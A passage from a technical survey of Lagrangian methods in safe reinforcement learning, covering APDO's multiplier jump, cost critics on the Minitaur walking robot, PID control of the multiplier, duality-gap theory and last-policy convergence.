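In the first episode, the future cost falls from 0.20 at the start to 0.02 at the last step because less time remains. If the limit is 0.20, the policy meets it exactly, but the inner loop lowers λ because the average future cost over the episode is only 0.11. In the second episode, the discounted future cost is small at the start and larger at each later state. If the limit is 0.5, the policy meets it, but the inner loop raises λ because the average is 0.65.

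This is consistent with the earlier advice to average predictions over many states, which assumed a long task with a steady cost and a limit converted to the critic's units. The choice of states matters a great deal in a short episode, but not when a steady cost continues indefinitely, because every state then has the same expected future cost.

In Liang et al.'s experiment, episodes last 15 steps and γ is 0.995, so discounting has little effect. If a policy exactly at their limit of 0.2 spreads its cost evenly over the episode, its average future cost is about 0.11. For that average to reach 0.2, the cost from the start of the episode has to be about 0.37. The inner loop would therefore converge to a λ that allows nearly twice the intended cost.

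That calculation assumes that the critic's predictions exclude costs after the end of the episode. But the printed targets always add a prediction for the next state, even at the last step. If the program did the same, the predictions would include those later costs. With a steady cost, the critic would predict about 2.7 for a policy exactly at the limit, more than 13 times the 0.2 it is compared with, and λ would be too high. The two errors affect λ_OFF in opposite directions, so we can't tell from the pseudocode alone whether it was too low or too high.

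The same substitution appears in later work. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, states the limit for the start state but optimises an average over stored data. The naïve offline approach that Xu and colleagues criticise also averages over the states in its dataset. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) defines the limit at the start but updates λ using states from the buffer. It also estimates the critic's error by subtracting the measured cost of recent episodes from the critic's average, but calls this estimate a heuristic because the two averages "involve different state distributions and remaining horizons".

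A simple remedy is to average Q_C over start states only, as in the constraint of *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023). With 300,000 transitions from 15-step episodes, the buffer in APDO would contain about 20,000 start states, which is plenty for an average. Wu and colleagues instead define the constraint as an average over the states that the policy visits. This removes the mismatch, but the limit no longer corresponds to a number of violations per episode.

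### How later updates correct the estimate

After the jump, APDO goes back to updating λ from the measured cost of fresh episodes. That cost covers each episode from its start and doesn't depend on a critic, so a biased λ_OFF need not leave a permanent error. If λ_OFF is too low, the measured cost exceeds the limit and λ rises, and if it is too high, λ falls.

However, the correction can be slow, so jumping to λ_OFF saves time only if λ_OFF is fairly close to the right value. Suppose λ_OFF is 4, the right value is 5, and the policy's real cost at λ = 4 is 0.37. The excess of 0.17 raises λ by 0.017 per batch. At that rate λ would reach 5 in about 60 batches, but it takes longer because the excess shrinks as λ rises. If λ_OFF is 6 instead, λ takes at least 50 batches to fall to 5, because each decrease is capped at 0.02.

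Updating λ from the critic throughout training can fail. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots using only camera images. When they updated λ from the critic's mean prediction over buffer states, the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the robots from learning safe policies. Standard techniques for reducing such bias didn't solve the problem. They then updated λ from the real cost of each training episode and got safe policies in nearly all of six Safety Gym tasks. They attribute the bias partly to how little of the scene the camera showed, so it may be milder in a task with full information. But their result supports using measured cost for the final adjustment, as APDO does.

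A cost critic can also fail completely. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a critic whose predictions should have been between 0 and 100 fell to about −800, and the policy's reward collapsed. The policy was trained to lower the predicted cost, and nothing stopped the predictions from going below zero. The remedy was to give the predictions a minimum of zero. The APDO pseudocode has no such minimum. If its inner critic failed this way, the predictions would be far below any limit and λ would drop to zero.

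### The point-gather experiment

Liang and colleagues tested APDO on point-gather, a simulated task from Achiam and colleagues. A point moves around a flat map containing two apples and eight bombs, whose positions change each episode. Each apple gives a reward of 10 and each bomb a cost of 1. The cost limit of 0.2 allows about one bomb every five episodes.

They compared APDO with the plain primal-dual method and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which computes a new multiplier at every policy update. All three used TRPO-style policy updates with the same batch size. APDO and the plain method also used the same step size, 0.1, which was the best of the four values they tried for the plain method. The comparison between these two is therefore reasonably fair, although the next value they tried was much larger, at 0.5.

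APDO reached an average reward of 11 with its cost within the limit after 45 epochs (2.25 million steps). CPO took 90 epochs (4.5 million steps) to do the same. Both methods reduced the cost to the limit about equally fast, so APDO's advantage over CPO was in reward. The plain method was still over the limit after 150 epochs (7.5 million steps). Its λ rose slowly, while APDO's jumped after a few epochs and settled much sooner.

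If the inner loop executed actions, as in the pseudocode, its 500,000 extra steps bring APDO's total to the equivalent of 55 epochs. CPO would then need about 1.6 times as many steps as APDO to reach a reward of 11, instead of twice as many. Both ratios could change with a different reward threshold.

It is also unclear which limit CPO had to meet. Achiam and colleagues used 0.1 for point-gather, while Liang and colleagues used 0.2 but write that they gave CPO the same parameters as in the original point-gather experiment. They probably raised CPO's limit to 0.2, since they describe both methods as reaching the limit. If CPO kept its limit of 0.1, it could hit only one bomb every ten episodes instead of one every five, which may explain part of its slower progress in reward.

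Results on point-gather are hard to compare with those in other papers for the same reason. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) uses the same rewards, costs and 15-step episodes but sets the limit at 4 bombs, 20 times the limit of Liang and colleagues, so a method can stay within it while hitting bombs in every episode.

Liang and colleagues also tried K_adj values of 1, 5 and 10. With K_adj = 1, the jump comes early, but the buffer holds only about 100,000 transitions, so λ_OFF can be very inaccurate. The estimate is more accurate with K_adj = 10, but the agent spends more epochs with a λ that is far too low. After comparing the three values on the same task, they used 5 for the main results.

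Liang et al. argue that APDO makes the step size easier to choose, because after the jump λ needs only small corrections. That is plausible, but APDO adds other settings to choose, including the number of inner updates, the inner step size and K_adj. They tested alternatives only for K_adj.

### How far the result carries over

The evidence for the speed-up comes only from the point-gather task, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used. Point-gather is also among the easiest tasks in the study by Achiam and colleagues, where the agents range from a point with 9 state variables to a simulated humanoid with 102.

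A single early jump in λ could fail on a harder task, such as one where Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. With the plain primal-dual method, the ant roughly met its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because running required a much higher λ, and dual ascent couldn't raise it quickly enough. If APDO adjusted λ at iteration 5, its buffer would contain hardly any data on running, and λ_OFF would reflect the cost of stumbling around. By iteration 350, APDO would be relying on ordinary dual ascent, which would again raise λ too slowly. Repeating the adjustment periodically might help, but Liang and colleagues describe and test only a single adjustment.

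Also, no theory predicts the speed-up. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) analyses the convergence of ordinary dual updates, in which the policy changes much faster than λ. A one-time jump in λ breaks that pattern in one epoch. Such an analysis could still apply to the rest of the run, starting from λ_OFF, but it wouldn't show that λ_OFF is a better starting value than zero. Liang and colleagues leave explaining the speed-up and choosing K_adj to future work.

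## Limiting falls on a walking robot: Ha et al. (2020)

Unlike APDO, which discards its cost critic once it has a value for λ, Ha and colleagues keep theirs throughout training, where it affects every policy update. They train a physical robot, the Minitaur, which starts with randomly initialised networks and learns to walk forward and backward in a 5 by 2 metre area without any simulated data.

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught the same kind of robot to walk in about two hours, but someone had to reset it whenever it fell or ran out of floor. They named manual resets and the lack of a safety layer as two of the most critical remaining problems. The 2020 system addresses both, and the cost critic is only one part of it.

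### Soft actor-critic and the entropy multiplier

Both projects use soft actor-critic (SAC). Its policy outputs a bell-shaped distribution for each motor command, and the program draws the command from it. **Entropy**, the average of −log π(a|s), measures how spread out the distribution is. SAC maximises reward plus α times entropy, so the policy keeps trying different actions until one is clearly better. In simulation, Haarnoja and colleagues found that high entropy helped the robot get past diving forward, a poor solution that often ended in a fall.

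The right α depends on the scale of the rewards, and the simulated Minitaur needed a reward scale about a hundred times larger than standard benchmark tasks did. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed α with a constraint that the expected entropy be at least a target value at every step. The multiplier for that constraint is α, which now rises when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

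Ha and colleagues kept this multiplier and added a safety constraint of the same form, with its own multiplier λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also presents the two multipliers as one formulation with different meanings. But the constraints differ because a policy can change its entropy in any state immediately, whereas a robot's tilt depends on its actions over many earlier steps.

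### The tilt constraint

At each step, the program computes a safety margin from the angle of the robot's torso:

f_s = min(π/12 − |pitch|, π/6 − |roll|).

The limits are 15° for pitch, the robot's tilt forward or backward, and 30° for roll, its tilt to either side. If the robot pitches by 5° and rolls by 12°, the margins are 10° and 18°, so f_s is the smaller, 10°. If it pitches by 25°, f_s is −10°, even if it doesn't roll at all. Ha and colleagues designed the constraint to prevent forward and backward falls, which can easily damage the motors.

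The constraint requires the expected value of f_s to be at least zero at every step. In the terms used so far, the cost is −f_s and its limit is zero. Unlike the costs in earlier sections, this one can be negative, because f_s is positive when the robot is upright.

### One step of training

About fifty times a second, the program does the following:

1. It draws an action from the policy, smooths it and sends it to the motors.
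2. It stores the state, action, reward, margin and next state in the replay buffer.
3. It updates the networks twice, using transitions from the buffer.

The reward critic, Q_R, learns from rewards in the usual way. A second critic, S, learns from margins, with the target

f_s + γ S(s′, a′).

S therefore predicts the discounted sum of future margins. It is a cost critic with the sign reversed, so a high value means that S predicts a safe future.

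The program changes the policy to reduce the average of

−Q_R(s, a) − λ S(s, a)

over stored states, with actions drawn from the current policy. SAC adds its entropy term to this. The program also adjusts λ to reduce the average of λf_s, which amounts to

λ ← max(0, λ − β × average f_s),

where β is the step size. This is ordinary dual ascent, in which λ rises when the average margin is negative and falls when it is positive.

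### How upright steps cancel out falls

Suppose the robot has a margin of +10° on 95 per cent of steps and −60° on the other 5 per cent, when it is toppling or on the ground. The average is

0.95 × 10° − 0.05 × 60° = +6.5°.

The constraint appears to hold comfortably, so λ falls even though the robot sometimes topples. With these margins, λ would start to rise only if the robot spent more than a seventh of its steps toppled.

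Real falls may take up even fewer steps, because an episode ends soon after the robot falls. If the margin in a 500-step episode is +10° for 490 steps and −60° for the last 10, as the robot falls, the average margin is +8.6°, so every episode could end this way without raising λ.

The constraint as written is stricter because it applies to each step separately, and steps 491 to 500 violate it in this example. Enforcing it that way would require a multiplier for each step, but Ha and colleagues use one λ for all of them. A single λ depends only on the average over steps, so good posture early in an episode can offset a fall at the end. Separate multipliers would not fully solve the problem, because if the robot topples at a different time in each episode, upright episodes can outweigh toppled ones at every step.

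Upright steps can't cancel falls if the cost is never negative. If the program recorded only the angle beyond the tilt limit, and zero otherwise, the first example would have an average cost of 3° instead of a margin of +6.5°. The designer would then have to choose a limit for that cost, since a limit of zero would forbid any excess tilt. A limit on the number of falls also works this way, whereas Ha and colleagues' constraint doesn't specify how many falls are acceptable.

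### What the critic sees and λ does not

The policy update uses S, which accounts for future steps, but the update of λ uses only the margin recorded at each step. The policy's penalty for a fall is therefore much larger than one would expect from the average margin.

With γ = 0.99, the weights on future steps add up to 100. A robot that stays upright with a margin of +10° has a predicted total of 1,000°. If it falls on the next step with a margin of −60° and the episode ends, the total is −60°. Most of the difference comes from the positive margins lost when the episode ends early. Training therefore strongly discourages the fall as long as λ is above zero. Once λ reaches zero, S no longer affects the policy's training, and only the reward discourages falling.

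The same arithmetic can make falling score better than staying up when the robot usually leans too far. If the margin stays at −5°, the predicted total is −500°, compared with −60° for falling at once, so S would be higher for the fall. This assumes that the target after a fall leaves out later margins, as Ha and colleagues' description of falls implies for their critics.

Ha and colleagues update λ from measured tilt rather than from S, so an error in S can harm the policy without also pushing λ in the wrong direction. Hogewind and colleagues found that a biased cost critic can ruin training when it also sets the multiplier. Ha and colleagues also avoid the mismatch in Liang et al.'s inner loop, which compares predictions from the middle of an episode with a limit for the whole episode.

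But the measured tilt may come from an earlier policy. The formula for λ averages the margin over states from the replay buffer and actions from the current policy. The margin depends only on the torso's pitch and roll, which the buffer already contains, so drawing new actions doesn't change the average.

Suppose the first 10,000 steps have an average margin of −10°, and the policy then improves to +5°. If the buffer keeps everything, its average stays negative for another 20,000 steps, or nearly seven minutes of walking, and λ keeps rising even though the current policy meets the constraint. λ would also respond late if the gait got worse. After 50,000 steps at +5°, a gait with a margin of −5° would take another 50,000 steps to bring the average down to zero. Roy and colleagues avoided such delays by using only fresh data for their multipliers.

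### What the rest of the system does

Several other parts of the system keep the robot training without help, and they would do so without a cost critic.

A scheduler keeps the robot in its area. Before each episode, it selects forward walking if the centre of the area is in front of the robot and backward walking if the centre is behind it. Alternating between the two tasks would not work, because the robot may learn one direction faster than the other. Each task has its own policy, critics and replay buffer.

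If the robot still approaches the edge, the program ends the episode early. The program still includes the prediction for later steps in the critics' targets, because the robot could have kept walking with more floor.

After a fall, a hand-designed stand-up controller gets the robot back on its feet. It pushes with the legs on the fallen side or changes their angles to roll the robot over. The motors are weak, so Ha and colleagues attached a cardboard box under the body to give the legs room to move. They also hung the cables from a rod above the robot so that it wouldn't get tangled.

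A filter removes rapid changes from the motor commands, which reduces wear from random exploration. It may also prevent some falls, but Ha and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

### Results on the real robot

On flat ground, the robot learned to walk in both directions in about an hour and a half, using a total of about 60,000 steps for the two policies. Haarnoja and colleagues had needed 160,000 steps for one policy. Ha and colleagues attribute the reduction to updating the policy at every step, whereas the earlier system collected data and trained on separate machines.

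In two of three runs on flat ground, no one had to intervene. The third run needed two manual resets, compared with about a hundred or more in the earlier project. This large improvement can't be credited to the cost critic alone, because two other components also reduced the need for intervention. In one session, the robot used its stand-up controller to recover from 16 falls and 33 flips, and Ha and colleagues estimate that it would have left the area 40 times without the scheduler. Together, the two components dealt with 89 events that might otherwise have needed a person.

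The critic was meant to prevent further falls, but a single session isn't enough to tell how many it prevented. Falls remained common, as the 49 recoveries show. Each recovery takes more than 12 seconds, so together they took about ten minutes of the session.

The system also learned harder tasks. It learned four policies, for walking forward and backward and turning left and right, in a total of 320,000 steps, and the robot could then turn a full circle on the spot within ten seconds. Ha and colleagues also trained it on a foam mattress and on rubber doormats with crevices, where the policies learned on flat ground didn't work. Learning to walk forward and backward took 200,000 steps on the mattress and 150,000 on the doormats.

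Training on these surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha et al. attribute the resets mainly to the smaller training areas, and partly to a stand-up controller that sometimes failed when a foot was stuck in a crevice. Both problems are largely unrelated to the cost critic.

### Fall counts in simulation

Ha and colleagues tested the safety constraint by itself in a simulator, where they could repeat training without damaging the robot. They trained each version with five random seeds for 150,000 steps.

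| Version | Falls during training | Average walking time per fall |
|---|---|---|
| No safety term | more than 100 | less than 30 seconds |
| Automatically adjusted λ | about 40 | 75 seconds |
| Best fixed weight, 1.0 | about 10 | 5 minutes |

The walking times assume fifty steps a second. The adjusted λ clearly reduced falls compared with having no safety term, and the robot still learned to walk. But the best fixed penalty in the reward, which used no separate critic or multiplier, gave the lowest fall count, a quarter of that with the adjusted λ.

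Margin cancellation may explain part of the gap. A fixed weight keeps penalising tilt even when the average margin is positive, whereas λ decreases. The adjusted λ may also have been too low early in training, when falls were common. The fall totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Ha and colleagues reply that searching for the best weight is infeasible on a real robot. Trying five weights on the Minitaur, at an hour and a half each, would take 7.5 hours and could cause hundreds of falls. A poor choice can also hurt performance. In their simulations, a weight of 100 made the robot so cautious that it lost reward. The comparison also favours the fixed weight, because they chose it after seeing the results.

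Still, they could have searched for the best penalty weight in simulation and used it on the robot. A weight might carry over even if a policy doesn't, but they didn't test this. Hand-set penalties had already worked on the real Minitaur in 2018, when Haarnoja and colleagues penalised sideways tilt with a weight of 0.5 and folded front legs with a weight of 1.

The reply is more convincing for surfaces that are hard to simulate, such as the mattress and the doormats. Ha and colleagues used the same tilt limits there as on flat ground. Someone still had to choose those limits, but before training, an engineer can reason about an angle more easily than about a penalty weight.

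### Use as a general baseline

Later papers often cite Ha and colleagues for a general method called SAC-Lagrangian or off-policy Lagrangian, which usually limits cumulative cost instead of tilt. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, for example, uses SAC-Lagrangian with a limit on discounted cost over an episode, which allows a few unsafe actions. Wu and colleagues point out that other methods, including WCSAC, also build on SAC-Lagrangian.

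Unlike the original, the version in *SafeRL-Kit* uses a binary cost, updates λ from the cost critic's predictions, and replaces SAC with TD3, an off-policy algorithm without an entropy multiplier. Results for this baseline therefore test the general approach, an off-policy cost critic with a multiplier, but not the algorithm that ran on the Minitaur.

In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used the toolkit to compare methods on six simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation after training, averaged over five seeds. The last column shows their own method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL).

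| Task | No constraint | Off-policy Lagrangian | USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged runner with a speed limit | 95.3 | 27.2 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor following a circle | 48.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Car driving in traffic | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The Lagrangian baseline reduced violations on every task but brought them close to zero only on the pole task. Zhang and colleagues write that it had significantly lower costs than Safety Layer and Recovery RL, but this isn't true of the speed-limit task, where those methods had violation rates of 12.7 and 15.1 per cent. The baseline's result for the robot arm is also identical to Safety Layer's, including the error margin, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

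USL trains its policy with a fixed-weight penalty on the part of the predicted cost that exceeds the limit in each state. It then corrects the policy's chosen action if the predicted cost is still too high. Safe states add nothing to the penalty, so they can't offset unsafe ones. On the speed-limit task, the penalty without the correction reduced violations to 5.1 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent for the Lagrangian baseline. This is only one task, but it suggests that how a method combines safe and unsafe states can matter more than whether its penalty weight adapts.

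*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) also credits Ha and colleagues with its "Lagrangian SAC" baseline but defines the cost critic differently. The critic's target assumes that the robot will take the safest available action at the next step, even if its policy would choose another. In the earlier example of a leaning robot that restores its balance three times out of four, the predicted cost for the upright state was about 0.20. With this target, the prediction would be zero, because a safe action exists, even though the robot doesn't always take it.

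Two papers from 2026 set λ from the measured cost of whole episodes. Like Ha and colleagues, they don't use the critic to set λ, but they don't use the tilt constraint. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this for several agents that learn together. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* does it for a single agent, and its method needed different settings for its two groups of tasks. On one navigation task, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003, the rate Ha and colleagues used for their networks, reduced the reward to almost nothing. Setting λ automatically removes the need to search for a penalty weight, but other settings can still need tuning for each task.

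## Adjusting the penalty without overshooting

Dual ascent can raise λ too far because the policy changes gradually. The policy's cost can stay above the limit for several updates after λ is large enough, and λ keeps rising during those updates.

### A run that never settles

In an invented example, the limit is 2 falls per session and the right multiplier λ is 4, at which a round of training leaves the number of falls unchanged. Each round removes half a fall per session for every unit of λ above 4 and adds half a fall for every unit below. The step size β is 2, and the run starts with λ = 0 and a policy that falls 4 times per session.

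| Update | Measured falls | New λ | Falls after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The first update already brings λ to the right value, but the robot still falls 4 times, so the second update doubles it. At update 3 the policy is exactly at the limit, but λ is still 8, so training keeps reducing the falls until there are none. λ then drops to zero and the falls return. The sequence repeats from update 7.

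The six measurements in one cycle average 2 falls, exactly the limit. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner that swings like this can show no total violation because cautious episodes cancel out dangerous ones. Counting only the falls above the limit gives a total of 4 per cycle.

A smaller step size gives worse results in this example. With β = 0.5, λ takes so long to rise that the falls peak at 6.1 and stay above the limit for six measurements in a row. With β = 6, only one measurement in three is above the limit, but λ jumps between 0 and 12.

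Stooke and colleagues saw much the same when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals among hazards. As they increased the step size, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and finally disappeared. The reward also fell, apparently because the penalty was switching between extremes and the robot could barely learn the task. Liang and colleagues use a one-time jump in λ to shorten its first climb, but they then switch to ordinary dual ascent, which can still overshoot.

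### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers have long had this problem with machines such as heaters, which go on warming a room after the thermostat reaches its target. Their usual remedy is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues noticed that dual ascent is a controller with only the integral term, and added the other two. After each measurement of cost, their method computes

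Δ = cost − d

I = max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, cost − previous cost)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D),

where the designer chooses the coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is dual ascent with step size K_I.

The integral term, K_I I, adds up past excesses. It responds slowly, but it is the only term that can hold λ above zero once the cost is steady at the limit. The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the current excess and becomes negative as soon as the cost drops below the limit. The derivative term, K_D D, raises λ while the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still under the limit. When the cost decreases, D is zero, so this term does not oppose the decrease.

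Suppose the limit is 2, I is 1, and the number of falls has just risen from 3 to 4. Then Δ = 2, I becomes 3 and D = 1. With K_P = 1, K_I = 2 and K_D = 1, λ is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The integral term alone would give 6. If the number of falls then drops to 1, λ is −1 + 4 + 0 = 3, compared with 4 from the integral term alone. Adding the proportional and derivative terms therefore makes the penalty stronger during the violation and weaker after it.

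In the example that never settled, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 stops the cycle. The measured falls become 4, 3, 1.5, 1.3, 1.9, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.0.

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. Plain dual ascent oscillated or overshot in most environments. In the goal task with the four-legged robot, a proportional term removed most of the oscillation for any K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. In another task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Each point in their comparison of settings averages only four runs, but the pattern held for three kinds of robot.

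*Saute RL* (2022), a paper on a different safety method, found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier and 19.9 with no constraint. The worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 with the ordinary multiplier. So the benefit of PID seems to depend on the task, the algorithm or the tuning.

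### Changing the objective or the policy's step size

The **augmented Lagrangian** is a much older way to damp the swings. It adds a penalty on the squared excess, (k/2)(C(π) − d)², to the ordinary penalty. In the policy gradient, the total weight on cost is then λ + k(C(π) − d), the multiplier plus a term proportional to the excess. Wu and colleagues' CAL, described earlier, adjusts its penalty weight this way.

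For a constraint that must hold exactly, the two methods change the policy identically. Stooke and colleagues argue that their version avoids an extra second-derivative term that could weaken the damping, but the same term appears in their equations once the proportional part of λ is written out.

Another option is to adapt the policy's learning rate to λ. Raising λ makes the policy's gradient larger, so a learning rate that worked at a low λ can become too big. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a simulated car. A learning rate of 0.0006 gave better results than 0.0003 with λ fixed at 1, but 0.0003 gave better results with λ fixed at 5.

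They therefore shrink the policy's learning rate as λ grows, while keeping the step size for λ constant. They derive one rule in which the rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/λ and another in which it falls with 1/λ². In four simulated environments, the adaptive rates did as well as constant ones or better, and training was steadier. Stooke and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing the whole policy gradient by 1 + λ. For the same combined gradient, the result is a third as large at λ = 5 as at λ = 1.

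They also rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, so that a given λ has the same effect in tasks with different reward scales. With this change, multiplying or dividing the rewards by 10 barely changed the learning curves.

### Zero duality gap and its conditions

All of these methods search for a good λ, which is only worthwhile if the right λ leads to the best reward allowed by the limit. For each λ, the highest value of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) over all policies is an upper bound on that reward, because the expression is at least R(π) for any policy that meets the limit. The λ that makes this highest value smallest gives the tightest bound. The **duality gap** is the difference between the tightest bound and the best reward within the limit.

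Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The second requirement is called **Slater's condition**. The result is not obvious because small changes to a policy can have complicated effects on its total reward.

The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are exactly the average of theirs. The problem therefore becomes a linear program, which has zero duality gap.

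Slater's condition also limits how large λ needs to be. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds it by the gap between the best reward and the reward of a strictly safe policy, divided by that policy's margin below the limit. For the fast and careful gaits from the first section, the bound is (85 − 70)/(2 − 1) = 15, which is also the right multiplier. But if the limit is zero and costs are never negative, no policy can stay strictly below the limit, so neither guarantee applies.

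The environment's transition probabilities also have to be fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is above zero when these probabilities are uncertain, and removing the uncertainty closes the gap.

### Where neural networks depart from the theory

Paternain and colleagues' result covers every policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. They show that the loss is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. If its action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most ε in total in every state, the shares of time differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1.

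Even a large network may fail to come close because of the form of its output. For example, the bell-shaped distribution in soft actor-critic can't make a long stride and a short step equally likely without also making the lengths in between likely.

The convergence proofs also require λ to change more slowly than the policy, and the policy more slowly than the critics. Each update of λ then uses the cost of a policy that is nearly optimal for the current λ. Under that condition, dual ascent moves λ downhill on a convex function, where every local minimum is also a global one. In practice, the policy network gets only a few gradient steps between updates of λ, and those steps may lead toward a policy that is only locally optimal.

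Chen and colleagues' bound on the distance from the best dual value has three parts. One shrinks with more updates, one is proportional to the step size for λ, and one equals the average error in the policy updates. More updates of λ don't remove the last part. To control it, they assume that the objective is strongly convex in the policy's weights, meaning it has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which isn't true when the policy is a neural network. The proofs usually also assume unbiased estimates of cost, but a cost critic's estimates tend to be too low, as described earlier.

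### When the right multiplier does not select a policy

Even with a perfect optimiser, finding the right λ may not be enough. Suppose one policy has reward 0 and cost 0, another has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0.5. The best solution uses each policy half the time, which gives a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5.

The first policy scores 0 − λ(0 − 0.5) = 0.5λ, and the second scores 1 − λ(1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5λ. The higher of the two scores is smallest at λ = 1, where both are 0.5. That equals the best reward within the limit, so the duality gap is zero and the right multiplier is 1. But as with the two gaits, the policies tie at the right multiplier. At λ = 0.99 the second policy scores higher, but it exceeds the limit. At λ = 1.01 the first scores higher, but its reward is zero.

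*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue et al., 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find λ and then solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It notes an exception for limits so strict or so loose that cost or reward dominates the problem.

In the example, dual ascent switches between the two policies, as it did with the gaits, and the average cost over the whole run approaches 0.5. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this result. If the program keeps updating λ and always uses a best policy for the current value, its long-run average cost meets the limit. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for λ and B is the largest possible gap between a step's cost and the limit. In the example B is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the average reward is at most 0.0125 below the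 best possible.

The guarantee doesn't cover a policy taken from the run at a chosen update. The paper's remedy is to give λ to the policy as an extra input and keep updating λ after training. The trained robot then switches between behaviours as its recent cost rises and falls. This suits a limit on wear, which builds up over time, but is less suitable for collisions, since the robot spends part of its time using a policy that breaks the limit.

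### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

Most guarantees apply to the average over all policies in a run, but a designer usually keeps only the last policy. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent switched between walking normally and lying on the ground.

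Averaging the weights of the saved networks doesn't help, because a network with averaged weights won't necessarily behave like an average of the originals. A designer could save many policies and pick one at random for each session. This would reproduce the average, but some sessions would use an unsafe policy.

Moskovitz and colleagues instead use **optimistic updates**, which replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the excess cost has dropped from 2 to 1, the update for λ uses 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, so λ stops rising before the cost reaches the limit. As long as λ stays above its lower bound of zero, this is the same as a controller with K_P = K_I and no derivative term.

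They prove that the last policy converges if the updates to the policy and λ are both optimistic, and that making only one of them optimistic isn't enough for some problems. A PID multiplier with an ordinary policy update therefore has no such general guarantee. That combination did settle in the example with falls, but there the policy responded to each new λ, whereas their proof assumes that both update simultaneously.

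Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for two methods that use the same constant step size for the policy and for λ. One uses optimistic updates, and the other adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on λ, which give the problem a single solution. They object that the older proofs, in which λ changes slowly, allow overshooting for any finite time. Training with a slightly stricter limit can also ensure, for both methods, that the last policy meets the original limit. Their extension to large problems converges only up to the error of the function approximation, so the guarantee for a neural network depends on how well the network fits.

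### Fixed, gradient and PI multipliers compared

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of these updates in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO on four navigation and four running tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They compared the best fixed value with dual ascent (the gradient update) and a PID controller, each at two cost limits. With ten random seeds per setting, this took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

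The controller had K_D = 0, so it was a PI controller. The table gives the average reward and cost on the navigation tasks over the last 5 per cent of training.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PI update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
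| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
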